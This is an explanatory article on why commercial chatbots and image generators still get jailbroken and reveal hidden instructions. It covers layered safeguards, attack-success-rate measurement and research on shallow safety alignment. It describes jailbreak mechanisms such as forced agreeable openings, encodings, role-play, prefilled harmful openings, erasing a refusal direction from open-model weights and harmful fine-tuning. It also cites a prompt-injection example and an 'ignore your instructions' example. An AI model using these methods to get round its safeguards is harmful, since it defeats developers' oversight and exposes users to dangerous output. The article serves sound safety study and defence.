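# Why commercial text and image generators still break their content rules and reveal their hidden instructions

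## How commercial text and image generators are restricted

Commercial text and image generators are AI systems that write text or make pictures in response to requests in ordinary language. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, offer them to the public as apps and rent access to other businesses that build products with them. The companies forbid some outputs, including malware, help with weapons and sexual images of children. They also give the systems written instructions that users usually do not see. Users and professional testers still get the systems to produce forbidden outputs and reveal these instructions.

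A jailbreak is an input or a conversation that gets a system to produce what its developer meant to block. No single mechanism does the blocking. A chatbot on the market sits inside several safeguards, which different people run at different moments, and the complaint that "the AI broke its rules" can mean that any of them failed. It helps to follow one request through. Suppose a shop runs a customer-service chatbot on a rented model, and a visitor asks it for working ransomware, software that locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. (An image service has a similar stack, with further checks on the picture itself.)

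### One forbidden request, layer by layer

A usage policy applies before the visitor types anything. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans ransomware by name and binds both the shop and its customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "malicious or abusive cyber activity" and, separately, "circumventing our safeguards". The company's staff use the policy to decide what the other layers should prevent and as grounds to remove a customer, but the policy doesn't stop anything by itself.

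Rules at this level fail mostly because they depend on facts no chatbot can check. Anthropic permits security testing on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, but a model has only the user's word for that. Sometimes a company deliberately relies on its policy, rather than the model, to deal with misuse. When OpenAI introduced its first written rules for model behaviour in 2024, it gave the example of a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods. OpenAI said the model should answer, even though a thief could ask the same question, because it considered that human misuse, which it could address by acting against the account.

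The model receives the visitor's message together with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer or the deploying business places before the conversation. The shop's part might tell the bot to discuss only the shop's products. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions by who wrote them. Root rules come from OpenAI, and no message can override them. Below them, in order, are OpenAI's system-level instructions, the developer's (here the shop's), the user's, and a set of guidelines that context alone can override. The ransomware request is therefore off-topic under the shop's rule, and OpenAI's rules forbid it whatever the shop wrote. In one of the document's examples, a system message announces a "safety testing mode" in which the model should comply with everything, but the model should still refuse a request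 for forbidden sexual content.

System prompts can make a model's answers safer. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site, improved the results. Products that run the same model without those instructions don't get that improvement. The weakness of system prompts is that the model receives them and the user's messages as one long sequence of text. Software outside the model labels each message with its source, but only training teaches the model how much weight to give the label.

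Then the model writes a reply. If its safety training has worked, the model itself refuses a forbidden request. Safety training is fine-tuning, done after the main training, that teaches a model to decline or reshape certain requests chosen by the developer's training staff. It usually fails when a request differs enough from the ones in training that the model no longer treats it as forbidden.

Safety classifiers are separate models that read a generator's inputs or outputs and block those they classify as forbidden. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes its classifiers as Claude models prompted or fine-tuned for the job, with several running at once and each checking for one kind of harm. When a classifier flags something, the system can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the reply altogether. With Claude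 Fable 5, a June 2026 model with unusually strong cybersecurity safeguards, a blocked request goes to a less capable model instead.

Anthropic's engineers also choose how suspicious the classifier should be. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they deliberately set it to block many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer the company calls the safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but causes more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. In a later post on the model's cyber safeguards, Anthropic said the classifier should always block ransomware but allow debugging and log analysis. Anthropic can make the setting stricter or looser, and after launch it adjusted the biology classifier to block many fewer harmless questions.

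If the model produces the ransomware anyway, account monitoring can still detect the misuse afterwards. OpenAI scans content and behaviour with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material, and then assesses the accounts that these tools flag. Anthropic summarises individual conversations and reviews an account's summaries together, because some misuse looks innocent when each part is viewed alone. Penalties range from a warning to the loss of the account. Monitoring can also affect how the model responds. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained that model so that its refusals can become stricter for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. However, the visitor already has the file by the time anyone suspends the account. If the shop rents the model, the account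 also belongs to the shop rather than the visitor, which makes it harder to identify one bad visitor.

Engineers call such an arrangement defence in depth, meaning that an attacker must get past several imperfect safeguards. If the model wrongly answers one forbidden request in ten and the classifier misses one in ten, only one in a hundred gets through both, provided the two failures are independent. They may well be related, because a disguise that gets a request past the model can also get it past the classifier.

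### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, developers train a neural network on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it. The resulting language model can continue almost any kind of document and has no list of forbidden subjects. It would continue a question about ransomware like any other text, perhaps with an answer or with more questions.

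Supervised fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller set of example conversations, whose replies the developer wants the model to imitate. Some examples pair a forbidden request with a polite refusal. After enough of these, the opening words of a refusal become likely whenever a request resembles the forbidden ones.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback goes a step further. The model writes several replies to the same request, and people working from written guidelines mark which they prefer. (OpenAI's first Model Spec served as such guidelines, as the software developer Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition*.) A second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score r that predicts those preferences. In the common version the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

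1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If a refusal scores 3 and working ransomware scores 1, the formula gives the refusal an 88% chance of being preferred. The developer then trains the language model to write higher-scoring replies, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. When testing reveals harmful outputs, Anthropic's staff can change the reward model.

Safety training can also teach a model to answer safely instead of refusing outright. For GPT-5, OpenAI adopted a method it calls safe-completions, which judges whether the model's reply is safe. Its older method, refusal training, judged whether the user's intent seemed good or bad. A model trained with safe-completions can give a general answer to an ambiguous question and leave out the dangerous detail. OpenAI found that the new method made models safer and more helpful than refusal training did, especially on questions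 with both good and bad uses.

Training makes a chatbot more likely to refuse certain requests, such as those about ransomware, but it doesn't add code that blocks them. Since a chatbot usually picks each token partly at random, it can refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. Developers report refusals as rates. OpenAI, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

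A safety classifier is also a learned model and also makes mistakes, but it is separate from the model that generates the reply. If the classifier's score crosses a threshold, ordinary software withholds the reply. A user who has persuaded the generator to break a rule therefore still has to get past the classifier.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt extraction

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. For example, a user wants ransomware, which the developer forbids, and finds a wording or a course of conversation that gets the generator to write it anyway.

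In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, to take control of the model. The *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, point out the odd line and send nothing unless the user asks again. Under OpenAI's ranking, quoted text and the contents of web pages have no authority.

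Prompt extraction means recovering a hidden system prompt through ordinary conversation with the model. The recovered text need not be dangerous. For example, a shop's chatbot might repeat what the shop told it to say about competitors.

The companies themselves use these terms inconsistently. Anthropic bans users from instructing its models to produce harmful outputs, "e.g., jailbreaking or prompt injection", as if the two were variants of one act, while OpenAI's overview of Astra reports robustness to each separately. Another example in the *Model Spec* has a customer tell a car dealer's bot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for one dollar. Many people would call that prompt injection, but it belongs with jailbreaks because the instruction came from the customer, not a third party. Anthropic mentions extraction as another type of "jailbreak", but says that it does not try to prevent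 it and publishes its system prompts anyway. A count of "jailbreaks" that mixed all three would be a very poor measure of how easily a visitor can get ransomware.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unblock. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only unblocks requests in the safety margin, which were probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour. Developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks most requests in a whole category of harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. This is a serious result, but AISI measured whether the model complied, and warns that compliance does not show whether the information was accurate or useful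 to a novice. In its safeguards plan, Anthropic reserves its most serious label for techniques that extract detailed, accurate and comprehensive answers to most questions in a field. A technique that yielded mostly vague or wrong answers could therefore meet AISI's test but not Anthropic's.

### What an attack success rate measures

Testers usually summarize their results as an attack success rate, which is either the share of forbidden requests that yield a forbidden output at least once or the share of attempts that do. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose testers try ten forbidden requests ten times each, and four of the requests produce one forbidden answer each while the other six produce none. The rate is 4% by attempt (4 of 100) and 40% by request (4 of 10). If all four forbidden answers had come from a single request, the rate by attempt would still be 4%, but the rate by request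 would be 10%.

With repeated attempts, the chance of at least one success quickly exceeds the chance of success on a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example in which p is 1% and K is 392, which makes the chance 98%. They took the number 392 from a published comparison whose researchers allowed their own method 392 tries at each request and a rival method one. The researchers reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for the rival, and concluded that theirs was better. The figures do not support that conclusion, because the first measures success in at least one of 392 tries and the second measures success in a single try.

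The same team showed how much repeating a plain request can raise its chance of success. An earlier evaluation had put 160 requests, with no tricks, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, and 31% had succeeded on a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues put each of the same requests to the same model fifty times, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and counted a request as successful if any of the fifty answers was. The rate came to 83%, though they used a different judge from the earlier evaluation, so the gap is only approximate. Both ways of counting are valid. The rate per request matters to someone who needs one working answer and can keep trying, while the rate per attempt matters to a company that wants to know how much forbidden text leaves its servers.

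Two studies that count successes the same way may still test different kinds of requests. Some of those 160 supposedly harmful requests were questions like how to use adult dating apps successfully, which no provider's policy forbids. Of the ten requests in the political category, the Microsoft team judged that a full answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, was borderline for seven, and was plainly allowed for two. A model that answers permitted questions like these can have a high attack success rate without breaking any policy.

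The judge matters as well. Most studies use a program, often another language model, to decide whether each answer counts as a success, and a judge's mistakes can fall unevenly on different models. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a study can expect to report is

(share of real successes caught) × α + (share of failures wrongly counted as successes) × (1 − α).

Two equally safe models can get different scores if the judge makes different errors on each. For example, attacks might succeed half the time against both models. If the judge catches 90% of the successful attacks on the first model and wrongly counts 30% of the failed ones as successes, the study reports a 60% success rate. If those shares are 76% and 16% for the second model, the study reports 46%, although the judge is right 80% of the time in both cases. Readers can seldom correct for any of this afterwards, because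 they would need detailed logs of individual attempts. A rate can be interpreted only alongside its unit, its requests and its judge, so a higher rate in one study than in another is weak evidence that one product is easier to break.

### The question in dispute

A restriction might fail because of unfinished training, a limit that no training can remove, or a choice by the developer. The companies' own documents contain some support for each explanation.

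OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several reasons why its models fall short of its written rules. Training can lag behind the document or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. Both problems seem fixable with more work, and the rise in refusals from 59% to 91.5% between two OpenAI models suggests that such work helps. The remaining problems seem harder to fix. Training can never cover every situation that arises in real use, and a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

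Anthropic goes further and says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Robustness here means adversarial robustness, which is how well a system keeps its intended behaviour when someone is trying to make it fail. Anthropic argues by analogy that no software is free of vulnerabilities either. That is a reasonable expectation but well short of a proof, and a company that sells a model has its own reasons to keep expectations modest.

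Companies mention their own choices less than any other explanation, though evidence of those choices is easy to find. Anthropic widened the safety margin for cybersecurity, narrowed it for biology, and does not act against prompt extraction. OpenAI allows the shopkeeper's question. AISI found that the strength of safeguards varies hugely with the provider, the type of harmful request, and whether the developer has released the model's weights. A limit common to all models would not by itself produce these differences, but such a limit could still exist, with some developers much closer to it than others.

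The idea of unfinished training is the easiest of the three to check directly. If it is right, a close look at a safety-trained model should reveal something specific that the training left undone.

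## The case that safety training is shallow

The idea that jailbreaks expose unfinished training goes back to 2023, when ChatGPT was new and users were sharing jailbreaks on social media. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why they worked, and later researchers have built on both.

One cause is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These aims usually agree, but a jailbreak can set them against each other by adding a harmless-looking instruction about the reply's form that the model can't easily follow while refusing. The model has learned from instruction training to obey such instructions, and from pretraining that a text which opens agreeably seldom turns into a refusal, and both work against its safety training.

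Safety training can also fail through mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to follow requests in rare languages, ciphers and file formats without learning to refuse harmful ones, because none of the refusals it was trained on involved those forms.

Wei and colleagues tested the leading models of the day, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, along with the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tried 30 methods on each of 32 forbidden requests from the companies' own adversarial testing, so the developers had already had a chance to train against these requests. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. The best single method got GPT-4 to answer 94% and Claude 84%. For every request and every model, at least one of 28 methods worked, though the team did not score the answers for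 accuracy.

The controls are better evidence about causes than the totals are. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests (7 of 32) when told to open its reply with agreeable words, and 6% when told to open with a neutral greeting. It answered 25% when instructions ruled out the usual phrases of a refusal, and none when given the opposite instructions. These results fit competing objectives, though the numbers are small. The best evidence for mismatched generalization is a comparison between models. GPT-4 answered 34% of requests written in a common computer encoding, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it couldn't make sense of them. The more capable model's ability to read the encoding also made it vulnerable to these requests.

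Only mismatched generalization is plainly unfinished work, since a developer could in principle extend safety training to whatever the model can read. Wei and colleagues were more pessimistic about competing objectives. Safety training usually penalizes a model for straying from its original version, so safety and plausible continuation conflict even during that training. Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models or more data alone would solve either problem. Claude v1.3 showed the limits of a narrow fix. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play method failed against it, but other methods still succeeded on every request. All of this evidence comes from the models' behaviour, because the team could not look inside either company's models.

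### How fine-tuning sorts requests

As a model processes a text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. If the model's weights are public, researchers can run it and record these activations.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built an artificial language to see what safety training does to these numbers. Each input combined a task with something to perform it on, and only the combination was safe or unsafe. (In English, "design" is harmless with "bicycle" and not with "bomb".) A small network therefore couldn't learn to refuse by spotting one bad word. The team taught it to refuse by three methods: imitating refusals, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and "unlearning", which also lowers the probability of the bad answers directly. They then averaged the activations for safe inputs and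 for unsafe inputs, and gave each new input x a score:

τ(x) = (distance from x to the unsafe average) − (distance from x to the safe average).

A positive score means the network represents x more like a safe input. Safety training separated the two groups, especially in the deeper layers, and stronger training methods separated them further. The team found the same separation when it gave 500 ordinary-language instructions to two Llama chat models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and to their versions from before safety training.

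Next they subtracted the old weights from the new ones to isolate what safety training had changed. The difference, ΔW, had a strong effect on unsafe inputs and very little on safe ones. It also had very little effect on successful jailbreaks, whose scores had moved towards the safe group, so the network was handling those jailbreaks like ordinary requests.

Another experiment supports the view that training had simply stopped too early. Jain and colleagues added more than the full ΔW to the old weights, moving them further in the direction that training had taken. The model with the weakest safety training became more resistant to jailbreaks and did as well as before on safe inputs. However, most of this work used an artificial language, and the team studied only successful jailbreaks. Their account describes what happens inside the model when a jailbreak succeeds, but it can't predict which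 jailbreaks will succeed.

### The refusal direction

Jain and colleagues also noticed that training had stretched out the unsafe activations, so that about 62% of their variation lay along one direction, compared with 12% for safe activations.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a line of this kind could control refusal in 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. Their definition is a subtraction:

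r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests).

The team computed r at many layers, at the tokens between the request and the answer, and kept the version that controlled refusal best. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the team removed the activations' component along r throughout the network, refusals fell sharply and the models wrote unsafe answers. When the team added r to the activations instead, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

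Erasing r barely changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, although scores on a test of truthfulness fell. Refusal seems to be a shallow addition, separable from the models' other abilities, and anyone who has the weights can remove it easily. A user of a commercial chatbot can't directly alter the activations, but a jailbreak may have a similar effect. In one small model, Arditi and colleagues found that a string of nonsense text that worked as a jailbreak reduced the component along r to about the level of a harmless request, while random text of the same length did not. They caution that they tested only one model and one such string.

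Later work still finds that directions control refusal, but it finds more than one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that controlled refusal instead of computing one from averages. They found several that worked independently of one another, as well as cones, which are sets of directions that still control refusal when mixed in any positive proportions.

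Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared directions in a model's internal activity for 11 kinds of refusal, from crime to questions that lack necessary information. The cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet pushing the model along any of them had nearly the same effect, making it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal. Removing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the model still declined 30 to 50% of requests in several categories unrelated to safety. So safety refusals depend on a small part of the network's activity, though more than one direction can produce them.

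Recognizing harm and refusing are separable. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) compared how three classes of jailbreak affect the model's harm and refusal signals. Role-play weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. Disguising the request as computer code weakened both, so that it looked much like a harmless request. Requests reworded by another AI model weakened the harm signal but still activated refusal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the refusal signal alone determines whether a model refuses.

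Jain and colleagues' account, in which the model processes a jailbreak as if it were a safe input, therefore fits the code disguise much better than it fits role-play. This difference also resembles the one between the two explanations from 2023. Role-play looks like competing objectives, where the model detects the harm but answers anyway, and the code disguise looks like mismatched generalization.

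*HARC* found that when prompts used role-play or rewording, both signals came back strongly while the model was writing the harmful answer, too late to change the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly found that the internal sign of harm became clearer as a harmful answer went on, provided that researchers inserted the markers that normally open the model's turn and read the activations there. These models have the information that the answer is forbidden, but their training has failed to make them act on it once they have started answering.

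### The first few tokens

It comes too late apparently because refusal is mostly a matter of how a reply begins. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found this link directly in three small models, where the refusal direction, translated into vocabulary, corresponded to words that open a refusal. In two of the models, a single push along that direction made the reply open that way every time.

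Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, had already measured how far into a reply safety training reaches. They call the problem shallow safety alignment: training that changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its output. They fed harmful answers to 330 requests, piece by piece, into safety-trained Llama and Gemma models and into the versions from before safety training. At each position they compared the two models' predictions for the next token, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

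D = Σ P(token) × log [P(token) / Q(token)].

P is the safety-trained model's probability for a token, Q is the original model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the two models' predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. D was high for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much lower after that, where the safety-trained model predicted much as the original would have.

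Two experiments show how much a model's safety depends on the first words of its answer. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with the opening words of a refusal, the figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. The chat version, which has safety training, normally gave no harmful answers. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it completed 42.1% of the answers harmfully, and this rose to 57.0% when they supplied 40 tokens.

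The same pattern appeared when the team deliberately damaged a model's safety training. Further training on 100 harmful examples raised the chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they repeated this with strong limits on how much the predictions for the first five tokens could change, and weak limits after that, the rate rose to only 4.6%, which implies that most of the safety training's effect was in those first tokens.

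Qi and colleagues suggest two causes of this shallowness, both in the training data. People who write example replies don't write ones that start helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the model's own replies, and once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces harmful text later in a reply for the reward model to penalize.

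Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why safety training is shallow. When a model learns to imitate a text, the training signal on each token is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the original model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2%, 1 − p is 0.98. Once the refusal has begun, the next words are easy to predict, and at a probability of 95%, 1 − p is only 0.05, so the model learns very little from the later part of the refusal. Lyu and colleagues prove that safety training will concentrate on the early tokens if the original model becomes almost certain of later ones. In the Llama models they measured, the probabilities rose quickly but reached values closer to 0.5 than to 1, so the theorem describes only a tendency in real models.

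Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also found that the training signal weakens over the course of the reply, and called the result incomplete safety learning. They ran a safety-trained Llama model alongside the original model and, at every step, penalized the tokens that the original preferred. Most of these were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were harmful in themselves. When four tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the penalty cut the share of requests that ended in harmful answers from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on general tests barely changed. This is good evidence that preferences left over from the original model caused the harmful answers. However, running two models at once is too expensive for most products.

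*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues more broadly that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has, so safety training makes existing refusals more likely and leaves the harmful abilities in place. The argument relies on studies of how models learn to reason, and applying them to safety is an inference.

### A worked example

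Suppose a safety-trained model opens with a refusal 99% of the time when someone asks for something forbidden. Suppose also that when it opens any other way, it continues harmfully 80% of the time. If a reply that opens with a refusal always stays safe, the chance of a harmful reply is

0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

If the context prevents the same model from opening with a refusal, the chance that it opens without one rises from 1% to 100%. The chance of a harmful reply rises a hundredfold, to 80%, even though the model itself has not changed.

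If further training lowers the second figure from 80% to 5%, the ordinary risk falls to 0.05%. A developer could reach the same ordinary risk by only raising the refusal rate at the opening from 99% to about 99.94%. The two models would then score the same on a test made of plain requests. Against a jailbreak that secures the opening, the first model would fail 5% of the time and the second 80%.

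Even if each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer, twenty independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one. The example also assumes, optimistically, that a reply that opens with a refusal stays safe. Lyu and colleagues found that harmful text placed in the middle of a refusal could turn the rest of the reply harmful.

### Training the rest of the reply

The obvious remedy is to train on the part of the reply that ordinary safety training neglects. Qi and colleagues made 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, which a human writer would be unlikely to produce. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on these, together with ordinary requests to keep it useful. The table gives the share of requests that ended in a harmful answer.

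| Test | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized nonsense text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual settings for randomness | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little usefulness. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred its answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The safety gains were large for so few examples. They support the diagnosis because the training addressed what was missing according to the theory, and several kinds of jailbreak became less effective together. But the gain was smallest against the optimized text, and someone able to retrain the model on harmful examples could still undo its safety training.

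How well the remedy works also depends on the model. Bach and colleagues trained four models of 7 or 8 billion weights to give up the original model's preferences in harmful contexts, then supplied a harmful opening. The rate of harmful answers fell from 23.0% to 0.5% in Llama-2 and from 96.1% to 16.4% in Qwen-3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It fell only from 85.9% to 44.3% in the older Qwen-2.5.

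Lyu and colleagues found a more basic limit. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the kind of recovery training Qi and colleagues used, then tested it by inserting 50 tokens of harmful text into its replies. The model failed on 9.0% of requests when the harmful text came at the start of the reply, as in its training, and on 22.3% when the text came later. They then trained the model to recover from harmful text at many points in the reply, each time choosing the point where it was most likely to go wrong. Failures on later text dropped to 3.4%, but failures at the start stayed about the same, at 11.0%. With 100 tokens at the start, both versions failed on about 21% of requests. The model recovered best in the situations it had trained on, which is a smaller-scale example of mismatched generalization.

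Other researchers have changed the order or conditions of training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and measured how strongly they suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100, well past the opening. The average was 9.0, up from 3.3 under a standard method. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) removed the refusal direction from a model's activations during training and taught it to refuse anyway, so that suppressing that direction would no longer be enough to jailbreak it.

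### Reasoning before answering

A model could also decide whether to help before it begins to answer. OpenAI's version of this, deliberative alignment, teaches a reasoning model the text of the company's safety policies and trains it to work through the relevant rules before it replies. This could help with mismatched generalization, since a rule against helping with ransomware applies to a request in any language or cipher, provided the model works out what the request means. It should also make the opening words of the reply less important.

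*ShallowDefend* (2026) measured that second effect in a model that writes an assessment of the conversation before it answers. The model's predictions differed from those of an otherwise similar model without the safety training. The difference was present throughout the assessment, was largest near the decision, and faded after it. The method therefore gives the model more text in which to notice a problem, but an attacker who gets it to reach the wrong decision may still meet little resistance afterwards.

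Reasoning about safety does not guarantee a safe answer either. When Bach and colleagues supplied harmful openings for Qwen-3's replies to 384 requests, the model mentioned safety in 145 replies, but 136 of those were still harmful. In most cases, it mentioned safety after producing the harmful content. After they trained the model, it mentioned safety in 231 replies, of which 196 were safe. For the reasoning to help, it had to come early enough and the model had to act on it.

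OpenAI's safe-completions method addresses the conflict between helping and refusing by allowing careful partial answers to be rewarded. The model no longer has to choose between obeying the user and opening with a stock refusal, which may partly explain why OpenAI saw safety and helpfulness improve together. But Qi and colleagues' point about reinforcement learning still applies. A reward for safe content can only correct harmful replies that the model writes during training, so a developer still has to deliberately put the model into bad situations and reward it for recovering.

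### From open models to commercial ones

Nearly all the evidence from inside models comes from open models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion weights, and several were already old when researchers studied them. The companies' current models are far more capable and were trained differently. Arditi and colleagues, whose largest model had 72 billion weights, say their result may not hold for leading commercial models. Qi and colleagues chose Llama-2 and Gemma because they considered their safety training the closest to what commercial developers used. That was a reasonable reason in 2024, but it has weakened as companies have added policy reasoning and safe-completions.

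The numbers vary a lot, even among small models. Bach and colleagues found that a harmful opening worked on 23.0% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Qi and colleagues, using different requests and openings, found rates between 42.1% and 57.0% for the same model. None of these percentages can be assumed to apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

The mechanism is more likely to carry over. Age alone doesn't explain it, since Qwen-3, the newest of the four models Bach and colleagues tested, did worst before they gave the models extra training. Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions in every model family they tried, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) applied their method to newer Llama and Qwen models. Lyu and colleagues attribute the shallowness to how easy a refusal is to predict once it has begun, which should apply to any model that learns by predicting the next token.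 When Wei and colleagues tested commercial models in 2023, changing only the requested opening words changed how often GPT-4 complied, as would be expected if its safety training were shallow.

Users of commercial models have less control over how a reply begins than people running open models, who can write its first words themselves. A company can refuse to accept an opening written by the user, though Qi and colleagues noted that in 2024 Anthropic let developers supply the start of Claude's replies. Where a company doesn't allow this, an attacker has to word the request so that the model produces the desired opening, and must also get past any safety classifier.

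OpenAI's and Anthropic's researchers could settle much of this by measuring, token by token, how far each safety-trained model differs from the version before safety training. Outsiders can't, because they don't have the weights of either version. The jump in OpenAI's refusals of cybersecurity jailbreaks doesn't show whether the newer model resists further into its replies or is only better at opening with a refusal. The case that safety training is shallow is strong for open models, but for current commercial models it is a good guess.

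The remedies are also incomplete. Recovery training, the most thoroughly tested, still failed on a few percent of requests in its best results and on about a fifth in its worse ones. More experiments of this kind could lower those rates but couldn't rule out other jailbreaks, so some researchers have turned to proofs about what any training can achieve.

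## The case that no training can make a model fully resistant

Researchers who come to the problem from computer security tend to doubt that safety training can ever be complete. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that companies should treat forbidden outputs as a security problem, manage it with access controls and monitoring, and stop expecting a better model to solve it.

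A developer trains a model on a finite set of examples, and the model has to generalize from them to everything else. Tests on typical requests measure how well it does on average, but an attacker can search for the exceptions and keep whatever works. On this view, jailbreaks are to be expected in any learned system with persistent opponents, and finding one is weak evidence that the developer trained the model badly. The security firm Gray Swan ran a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models. Dziemian (2026), writing for the firm, reports that some attempts succeeded against each model.

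The idea that no training can make a model fully resistant is older than chatbots. By 2014, when Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy wrote *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, researchers knew they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Later researchers found signs that resistance to such changes reduces accuracy, and built defences with mathematical guarantees for particular models, as *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) recounts. Those guarantees typically cover changes up to a fixed size. A jailbreak can change every word of a request, so it is much less clear what a similar guarantee for a chatbot would cover.

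### Rare behaviour in a trained model

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this expectation into a theorem. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one badly behaved:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

Here α is the weight of the bad source, P₋, before any prompt. Safety training makes α small. But the model predicts each sentence from all the text before it, so by Bayes' rule, a prompt that the bad source is much more likely to produce than the good source is shifts weight towards the bad source.

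Wolf and colleagues score sentences from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. They assume that the bad source's average score never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. They then prove that, as long as α is above zero, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero. A prompt of this many sentences is long enough:

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

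β measures how strongly each sentence of the prompt favours the bad source. If β is 5, each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad source by about 148 on average. With ε at 0.1, the formula then gives 3.5 sentences when α is one in a million and 6.3 when α is one in a trillion. Training that makes the behaviour a million times rarer forces the attacker to write about three more sentences.

The team also found that two common protections make an attack longer but don't remove the guarantee that one exists. Good instructions placed before the conversation, as in a system prompt, lengthen the prompt an attacker needs roughly in proportion to their own length. In a long conversation, the model's own refusals also count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them.

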